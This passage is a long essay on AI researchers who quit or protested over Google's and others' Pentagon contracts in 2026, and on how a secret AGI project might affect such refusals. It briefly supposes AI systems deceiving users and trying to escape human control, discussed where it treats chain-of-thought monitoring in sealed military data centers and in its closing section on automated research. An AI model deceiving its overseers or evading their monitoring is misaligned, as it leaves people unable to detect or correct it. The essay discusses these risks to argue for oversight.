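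Turner had less success with famous academics. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell to support Anthropic publicly. Bengio's office declined. Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to try, and his organization promised to poll its members on a statement. Turner says that neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared, and that one reason the organization's director gave him was that Anthropic had already announced it would not give way. This is only Turner's account. Both academics had signed a call for an international ban on autonomous weapons five months earlier, but they evidently found it harder to intervene in this dispute.

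The largest protest was the April letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. By early May it had around a thousand signatures, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan. The signers asked Pichai to "reject any classified workloads", because they saw no other way to guarantee that the military would not misuse Google's AI. Turner did not think a ban on all classified work was the right limit, but he signed because he considered it better than no limit. The signatures are therefore not a reliable count of people who object to classified work in principle.

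### Google's contract and the agreements of May 1

Google's classified contract, reported on April 27, allows the Pentagon to use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

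Google might not find out if the Pentagon ignored the statement. Turner guesses that the company supplies servers to a military data center with no connection to Google's own, so nobody at the company can see what officers ask the model to do. Such isolation is normal for classified systems. Anthropic's contract limits did not solve this problem either. Turner says Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, its model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

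On May 1 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. This made it harder for Google employees to avoid military work by changing jobs, since many of the companies that could match their salaries had signed similar agreements.

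Several things had changed since Maven. Google could now point to competitors that had accepted the same terms, and it had seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Laura Nolan thinks layoffs across the industry had weakened the staff's bargaining position. That can be true of ordinary engineers even while companies compete fiercely for a few top people. Many employees did not know about the contract because Google never announced it internally. Maven had been a single project with a known purpose, but under the 2026 contract the Pentagon does not have to tell Google about each new use, so employees may never learn of a specific project to organize against.

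### The people who left

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon deal. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She believed AI had an important role in national security, and complained mainly that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its limits. OpenAI replied that its contract ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski said she would take a short break and then keep working on AI for physical machines.

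Turner had begun his campaign in January, after federal immigration officers shot two people dead and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their department. When the Pentagon started pressing AI companies, he turned to the military contract. He used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms that Google could offer instead. It called for Google's chief scientist to appoint a review body to advise on government contracts, and for a yearly report to the company's AI staff on any advice that executives overruled. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the proposal and liked it. Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never evaluated it as far as Turner knows. Throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use"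 deal.

After Google signed the contract, Turner found he could no longer work. He had been thinking about leaving since February, partly because he might do better AI safety research elsewhere. He believes he would have stayed a few more months without the contract, so it may have affected when he left more than whether he left. Researchers who leave a top laboratory for a rival usually get a large bonus, but Turner approached no rivals and turned down OpenAI's safety team when it contacted him. He was unemployed when he published *Why I left Google DeepMind* on July 15.

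At the time, Turner knew of only one other person who had left Google over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, titled his May 18 farewell note "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". Collins reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that he called his resignation "unavoidable" after the Pentagon contract, but also complained that Google had quietly dropped its goal of becoming carbon neutral. His departure became public in June, and he apparently had to serve notice until August. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he stepped away from AI work covered by the deal during that period.

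Mayrhofer was unusually secure financially. He acknowledged that he could afford to leave because he had tenure, and he did not blame colleagues who stayed, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Rotblat also had a university post waiting when he left Los Alamos.

Jeff Dean left Google in August, but he probably should not count as a protester. He and several colleagues were starting a company in which Google would invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner welcomed the news because Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner admitted that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon contract. Google's investment makes it even less likely that Dean left on moral grounds.

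Hassabis, his fellow DeepMind founder Shane Legg, and DeepMind itself had signed the same pledge. Turner argues that anyone who signed it and still works on Gemini is breaking it. A signer could answer that selling a general-purpose model without a firm ban on weapons is different from supporting weapons. The 1985 missile defense pledge was much easier to judge, because its signers had promised to refuse money from one program. A Google executive cannot easily know whether the 2018 pledge has been broken, because the relevant uses are classified. Turner thinks this ignorance is no excuse, because the company chose to give up control over how the Pentagon uses its AI.

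Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were insufficient for safe and responsible use of AI in military and classified settings. He also worried that Google apparently could not veto how the Pentagon used its models and seemed to know little about that use. He had made some of the same criticisms in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, while he still worked there.

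### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime gag

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined Google DeepMind in 2023. She worked on moving electricity through the grid more efficiently, on a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI. While on maternity leave she became increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. She returned in August 2025 and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language.

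*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google's Pentagon contract became public. She used sick leave and vacation until she formally left on October 20. By then, her objections went beyond the two military contracts. In her farewell letter, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil". She was therefore rejecting much of the company's work, including the research she had once hoped would cut carbon emissions.

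Liguori risked a lawsuit by speaking to the press. Google's employment contracts in Britain forbade staff to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. She had been prepared for Google to fire her, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion. She spoke anyway because she thought the public should know and did not consider stating facts to be criticism. She also said colleagues feared retaliation, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews. Google's spokesperson replied that the company had safe channels for employees to raise concerns and strict policies against retaliation, and that it reviewed government contracts under its AI principles. The spokesperson's reply did not address the lifetime clause.

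After the October resignations, other researchers in Britain checked their contracts and protested a lifetime gag clause. Google first dropped the clause for new employees only, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In the same week, an executive told the British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticized Google after leaving. This was the clearest concession Google employees won in 2026, although it concerned their own contracts and not Google's contracts with the Pentagon. It still helped anyone who wanted to explain a resignation. A company can waive such a clause, but people who once held a security clearance may face prison if they reveal secrets.

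### Signatures, resignations and contracts

By the end of October the press had named four people who left Google at least partly over military work: Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori. That is about one departure for every 250 signatures on the April letter. The ratio was probably similar in 2018, when several people resigned and roughly 4,000 signed a letter.

The signers had asked Google to reject a contract but had not promised to quit if it didn't. More than four people resigned, since the BBC spoke to other employees who had left or were preparing to leave, though it gave no total. Some may have quietly moved to another company, especially since Google DeepMind was already losing people to rivals and startups. Staff in Britain who knew about the lifetime clause had a good reason to give a different explanation for leaving, or none. Even if twenty people left over the contract, they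 would be only 2% of the signers.

There is no sign that the protests changed the terms of Google's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI responded more to its critics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff had objected and at least one had resigned, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT. OpenAI sells to the public and had an obvious reason to worry about the boycott, so Kalinowski's departure deserves at most part of the credit.

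Turner had put his hopes in a few people Google could hardly replace, and thought Dean alone might be able to persuade Pichai. He feared that a larger group would be easy to split. Google could offer its most senior members a retention bonus of, say, $15 million each, and once a few accepted, the others would no longer trust one another to leave. As far as Turner knows, Dean never threatened to resign over the contract, so nobody tested this theory. The failure of the 2026 protests is therefore weak evidence of what a determined group of leading researchers could have achieved.

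### People who left over AI safety

Other researchers quit AI companies in the autumn of 2026 because they thought the technology itself was becoming too dangerous. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

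These departures do not count as refusals of military work. Coxon's resignation can hardly have been a protest against his company accepting the Pentagon's terms, because the company had defied the Pentagon. A researcher who fears that companies are building dangerous systems too quickly may have no objection to the armed forces using today's models, while another may think the danger from future systems is exaggerated but refuse to help choose bombing targets. Biddle draws the same distinction, describing Liguori as quitting over what Google was already doing rather than over a possible catastrophe.

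Some people held both views. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was also inadequate for developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Turner's argument connects the two concerns more directly, because it makes secrecy a safety problem even if every military use is lawful and justified. One of the best ways to catch an AI system deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. He expects that a sealed military data center will not, by default, have staff trained to do this. A system trying to escape human control would then be weakly supervised and close to powerful people and equipment.

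### The case for staying

Hassabis defended cooperation with the military by arguing that companies must work with democratic governments for democratic values to prevail. He also preferred taking part in decisions to relying on formal rules. He had once tried to put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later said such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Someone who shares this view could reasonably stay at Google to influence each decision from inside, even after one goes against them.

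Turner answers that the Pentagon contract was as clear a test as Google would ever face, and that the people who had a say in it did not obtain one binding limit. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says Google's terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. He also rejects the idea that a company must either accept everything the government wants or abandon democracies to their enemies. He says Google could have offered to help with missile defense, for example, while refusing to let its models choose human targets without supervision.

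This is a strong criticism of how Google's leaders used their influence, but it doesn't show that employees have no influence. Turner acknowledges that an internal ethics review led Google to stop bidding for a military drone contract. Dean's signature worried Pentagon officials partly because he was still Google's chief scientist. Turner's own plan depended on senior people who still worked there and could threaten to leave, because once they had left, Google would have had nothing further to lose by ignoring them.

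Staff who stay can also act together, as DeepMind employees in Britain did in May 2026 when they voted to unionize over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The anonymous researcher who spoke to Fortune that month wanted to use what little leverage remained to get more openness about the contracts. Liguori also saw value in fighting from inside and tried it for several months, but the strain became too great, and her disgust with Google eventually made it impossible to stay.

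## How a secret AGI project would differ from the earlier programs

The researchers who protested in 2026 worked for companies that had sold AI to the military, and most could look for another job in the same industry. A secret AGI project might leave them with nowhere comparable to go, because the government could take control of the computing power that frontier research needs. As of early December 2026, no such project is publicly known, and the government has announced no plan for one. But several people have proposed one, and officials have used, or threatened to use, some of the powers it would depend on.

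### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. But it suggested long-term government contracts for the leading AI companies and did not propose moving their staff to a closed site.

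*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) made a more detailed case. The brothers, who run Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They argue that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, so an American breakthrough might help China before it helped the American government. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They want work on secure data centers to begin at once, because construction takes years and they expect the government to realize suddenly that it needs a project.

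Readers cannot check much of this, since many of the interviewees are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out. Harris and Harris also concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control, in which case a better-guarded project would protect the technology from theft without making it safe.

Some people want public ownership for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the national security state. Nationalization for those reasons would not have to lead to a secret project.

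Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND paper which argues that nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, so the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. RAND recommends better information about who is using large amounts of computing power, technology for verifying international agreements, and emergency plans. RAND and the Harris brothers agree that the government must prepare before a crisis, but they disagree about what it should prepare for.

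A gradual takeover would probably also produce fewer refusals than a sudden one. People probably find it easier to go along with a series of small steps than to accept one large one. The physicists of 1943 and 1950 received an offer and had to answer it. If a company first signed a classified contract, then restricted publication, then asked one team to apply for clearances, its researchers might never reach a point where they had to decide whether to take part. Google's employees learned of their company's classified contract only after it existed.

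Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Department of Defense, is among the critics of secrecy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) point out that the Manhattan Project had to build one weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They think a secret military program would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public suspicious of AI, as they believe the bomb made people suspicious of nuclear power. They also doubt that anyone can keep secret the knowledge that has spread around the world since 2017. They prefer an open, civilian program like Apollo. By their estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today.

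An Apollo-style program would suit a scientist like Edward Condon, who hated the secrecy at Los Alamos but kept working on uranium for the bomb. It would not satisfy someone who thinks nobody should build AGI. It might also become less open than its supporters hope, because Chessen and Martell agree that the most expensive models need protection from theft.

### What the government has done so far

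The Trump administration's public AI measures have mostly been voluntary. The June 2026 executive order does not force companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In September, the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that a separate order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

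In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its announced task is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), although its name and the choice of leader may suggest a secret program.

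The Manhattan Project comparison better fits the Genesis Mission, launched by Trump in November 2025, since officials say its urgency and ambition are comparable. But the mission funds the use of AI in science. According to 心智观察所's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article, the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 projects in July 2026, 168 of them led by universities.

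A small secret project could go unreported, but one that trained frontier models would be much harder to hide. It would need huge amounts of electricity and many scarce chips, and well-known researchers would leave their companies and stop publishing.

### Powers over companies and supplies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most obvious way to compel an AI company to help. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it on February 24, 2026, during the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) distinguishes two powers that the law gives the president. The first puts government orders ahead of a company's other customers, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The second is much broader and lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities"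 for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since.

Rozenshtein thinks much would depend on whether the government wanted a product that already existed. The government could argue that a model without contractual limits on its use is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells. The law's broad language about allocation somewhat favors the government. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks would look more like a demand for a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. In either case, a company would probably obey under protest and go to court immediately, because disobeying is a crime.

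An AGI project could also use the allocation power on chips and data centers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the government might take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalizing the companies, without buying or seizing them. The same source warns that lawyers dispute whether this would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could plausibly make these findings about advanced AI chips.

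Congress must renew these powers regularly, and most were due to expire on September 30, 2026. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times but let it lapse for some weeks in late 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone says they can arguably place new orders under some existing ones. In a real emergency, Congress would probably restore the powers quickly.

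The Defense Production Act gives the government very little power over individual employees. It excludes employment contracts from the orders a president may impose. The original law also included powers to cap wages and settle labor disputes, but Congress let those expire in 1953. The act provides for a reserve of industry executives who could serve in government during an emergency, but they are volunteers. The president might therefore force a company to work for the project, but could not use this law to stop its researchers from resigning. To hold them in their jobs, Congress would have to bring back something like the wartime draft, which kept young technicians in uniform at Los Alamos.

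Officials can also punish a company for refusing, which puts indirect pressure on its staff. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude the company's models from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed how companies behaved.

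### What a researcher could publish after leaving

Secrecy law could restrict an individual more than the Defense Production Act could. The government mostly cannot classify a company's own training methods today, but it could classify new methods that the company developed for a secret project. A researcher who later left could still use whatever she had known when she joined, but could not reveal the project's improvements. The two would be hard to separate, because many improvements in machine learning are small changes to methods that everybody uses. She might end up like Theodor Rosebury, who needed a published source before he could mention experiments he had led.

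Some agencies also require former staff to submit their writing for review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had skipped this review, although the government had not argued in court that the book contained secrets. If an AGI project used similar agreements, a former member might have to submit drafts of her papers for government review, and a delay of a few months can make a paper on AI obsolete.

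Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government files. No American law treats AI research in general this way. If Congress passed one, it would restrict people who had refused to join the project as well as people who had left it. Max Born could refuse to work on the bomb and still publish about solids and liquids, but such a law might cover most of an AI researcher's field.

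None of these laws would directly bar a former member from joining another AI company. But she would have to avoid ideas she had learned in the project, and could not fully explain to her new colleagues which ideas those were, so a cautious employer might prefer someone else. These restrictions would probably make some people refuse to join, and make those who had joined slower to leave.

### A perceived race instead of a declared war

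Feynman, Bethe and Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Their native or adopted countries were fighting for survival. Recruits for an AGI project today would hear about a race with China, which is a weaker reason than a war to give up one's freedom. In this respect, conditions resemble early 1950, when Bethe could refuse to work on the hydrogen bomb without feeling he was abandoning soldiers in the field.

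Researchers can also judge the race for themselves to some extent. Nobody at Los Alamos could inspect the German uranium project, but Chinese companies publish some of their models, and anyone can test them. Harris and Harris consider China's laboratories genuine contenders and say the race has already begun. Chessen and Martell fear that a Manhattan Project for AGI would help cause the militarized race it was meant to win. A recruit who agreed with them would see joining as contributing to that race.

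Because there is no war, refusal should be more common than it was in 1943, but that could change within weeks. The Korean War brought Bethe back to weapons work, and a war over Taiwan, or a devastating cyberattack that people blamed on China, might have a similar effect on AI researchers.

### Recruits who already know the arguments

Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were building. AI researchers could not be kept that ignorant, because they have worked on the technology for years and have read public arguments about whether it could kill everyone. Compartmentalization could hide what the government meant to do with AGI, or how close the project was to succeeding, but hardly the fact that the aim was AGI.

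More people would therefore have reasons to refuse before they started, and fewer would find one after joining. This would probably make the people who did join more committed than the staff of Los Alamos, some of whom signed up to stop Hitler and kept working there after he died. It would also make protest from inside less likely, because the people most likely to protest would have stayed away.

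However, some people who know the dangers might join a secret government project because they think it safer than a badly guarded company. Some of the insiders Harris and Harris interviewed had complained that their companies ignored the risk of theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had criticized its security in an internal memo. He then wrote an influential essay predicting that once officials understood the stakes, they would seriously consider locking down the laboratories or nationalizing the research.

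Others might join on conditions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a channel through which technical staff could dispute a decision anonymously, with somebody else presenting their case. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts would have legal authority to block the training of a new model. In 1943, Rabi and Bacher won terms that kept the scientists out of uniform but did not change the laboratory's purpose. The paper's proposed terms would address many AI researchers' main objection, that the project might build something it could not control, though a government in a hurry might not honor those terms.

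### Researchers whom the project could not clear

Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. They treat this as a security problem, since the Chinese government is known to pressure people with families or money in China. Only American citizens can normally get a security clearance, so a classified project would lose these researchers, and many from friendly countries, before anyone could refuse to join.

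Such an exclusion could be very disruptive. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter two weeks later let the company's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5.

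The legal basis of the order was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control law, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had previously held that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. If the courts accept the new reading, the government could restrict foreign researchers at any AI company without classifying anything. The partial retreat suggests that officials found it impractical to shut out people who help build and run the models, though two weeks is a short trial and the department may have had other reasons.

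The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Fermi and Bethe came from enemy countries, and Groves made an exception to the nationality rule for Rotblat. A government that badly wanted a particular researcher could presumably make an exception again. But Fermi and Bethe had fled fascism, and officials found it fairly easy to believe they wanted it defeated. Many Chinese researchers in California moved there for a good job and still have parents in China, which makes them more vulnerable to pressure even if they are loyal.

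Excluding foreigners would shrink the pool of recruits, so each refusal by an eligible American would harm the project more. It would also leave many capable people outside the project with no duty of secrecy and some reason to resent it. The United States lost Qian Xuesen to China's missile program after withdrawing his clearance, and a secret AGI project could exclude far more people at once.

### Fewer employers and more money

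A physicist who refused weapons work in the 1940s could usually find a good job elsewhere, such as at a radar laboratory during the war or a university after it. Physicists who disliked the isolation of New Mexico could work on the hydrogen bomb from Princeton, where John Wheeler set up Matterhorn B.

AI researchers have many alternatives now, but a centralized project could remove the ones they care about most. A university can support excellent work on small models, but it can't train a large one without enough chips. If the government allocated those chips to the project, researchers could still refuse to join, but they would have to give up frontier work, change subjects or move abroad. That would deter some people from refusing, especially those who are ambitious or who think they can make the technology safer only by working on the most capable models. It would matter much less to theorists,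 who need little computing power, or to people who want to leave AI altogether.

Personal wealth, however, would make it easier for some scientists to refuse. Almost all the physicists of the 1940s needed a salary. Some early employees of AI companies are rich enough never to work again, and they tend to be the senior people a project would most want. A civil service salary would not attract them, and federal rules on conflicts of interest might require them to sell their shares. Wealth should therefore make refusal more common among senior staff than among junior staff, many of whom have mortgages or shares they do not yet own.

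But a fortune in company stock gives its owner a stake in the company, and the government can damage a company that defies it. A researcher who has not yet sold their shares might stay quiet to protect the price. If the government seized the companies and gave the owners "$20 and bus fare", as Ackerman proposes, the unsold shares would be worthless and many of their holders would need jobs again. If it bought the companies at market price instead, it would give the project's most valuable recruits enough money to leave.

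### AI as a substitute for researchers

The newest difference is that AI now does a growing share of AI research. In early 2025, insiders at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of the lab's code and that they expected the share to reach 75% by the end of the year. Writing code is only part of research, but no earlier weapons program had anything like this.

When Feynman declined to work on the hydrogen bomb, Los Alamos had to do without him. An AI company that loses a researcher today keeps the models she helped train, and can run thousands of copies of them at once. A secret project could obtain those models by contract, or perhaps by compulsion, even if most of the people who built them refused to join.

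If AI doubled each researcher's output, a project that recruited only half the people it wanted might advance as fast as a full staff would have without AI. Refusers would then have much less power to stop the work. They would keep more of their power to affect a race, because a rival with the same tools and a full staff would still be twice as fast. However, research also depends on computing power, and if a project were short of chips, having half the researchers might not slow it very much.

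Harris and Harris expect AI to soon carry out most or all of AI research, with millions of agents working much faster than people. This would include choosing what to try, which people have often assumed would stay with experienced researchers while machines took over routine coding. If Harris and Harris are right, a refusal will set a project back less and less as the models improve.

A few people would probably still matter, because a research program can fail by working efficiently on the wrong problem. Los Alamos spent years on a hydrogen bomb design that could not work, until Ulam and Teller found a different approach. AI has made discoveries of that kind in other fields, so a project might not need a person to make them, but someone would still have to decide which of many promising results to pursue with a limited supply of chips.

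An AI company's staff also know things about its systems that outsiders would need time to learn, such as which shortcuts went wrong in an earlier training run. Carrying out an order to retrain a model against its makers' wishes would depend heavily on these people. They would have the most leverage if they all refused together in the first months, and less as the project's own staff and models learned the system.

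Human judgment probably matters most for deciding whether the project is safe. An AI system that helps to build its successor may make mistakes, or deceive its users, in ways that only an expert would notice. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the technical teams working directly with the models would be the first to learn of a new danger. It recommends that a board set limits on what automated researchers may do, with closer supervision as they speed up the work. If the researchers most worried about losing control of AI stayed away, AI might make up for their lost output. The project might then hardly slow down, but fewer people inside it would be inclined to ask for a pause.
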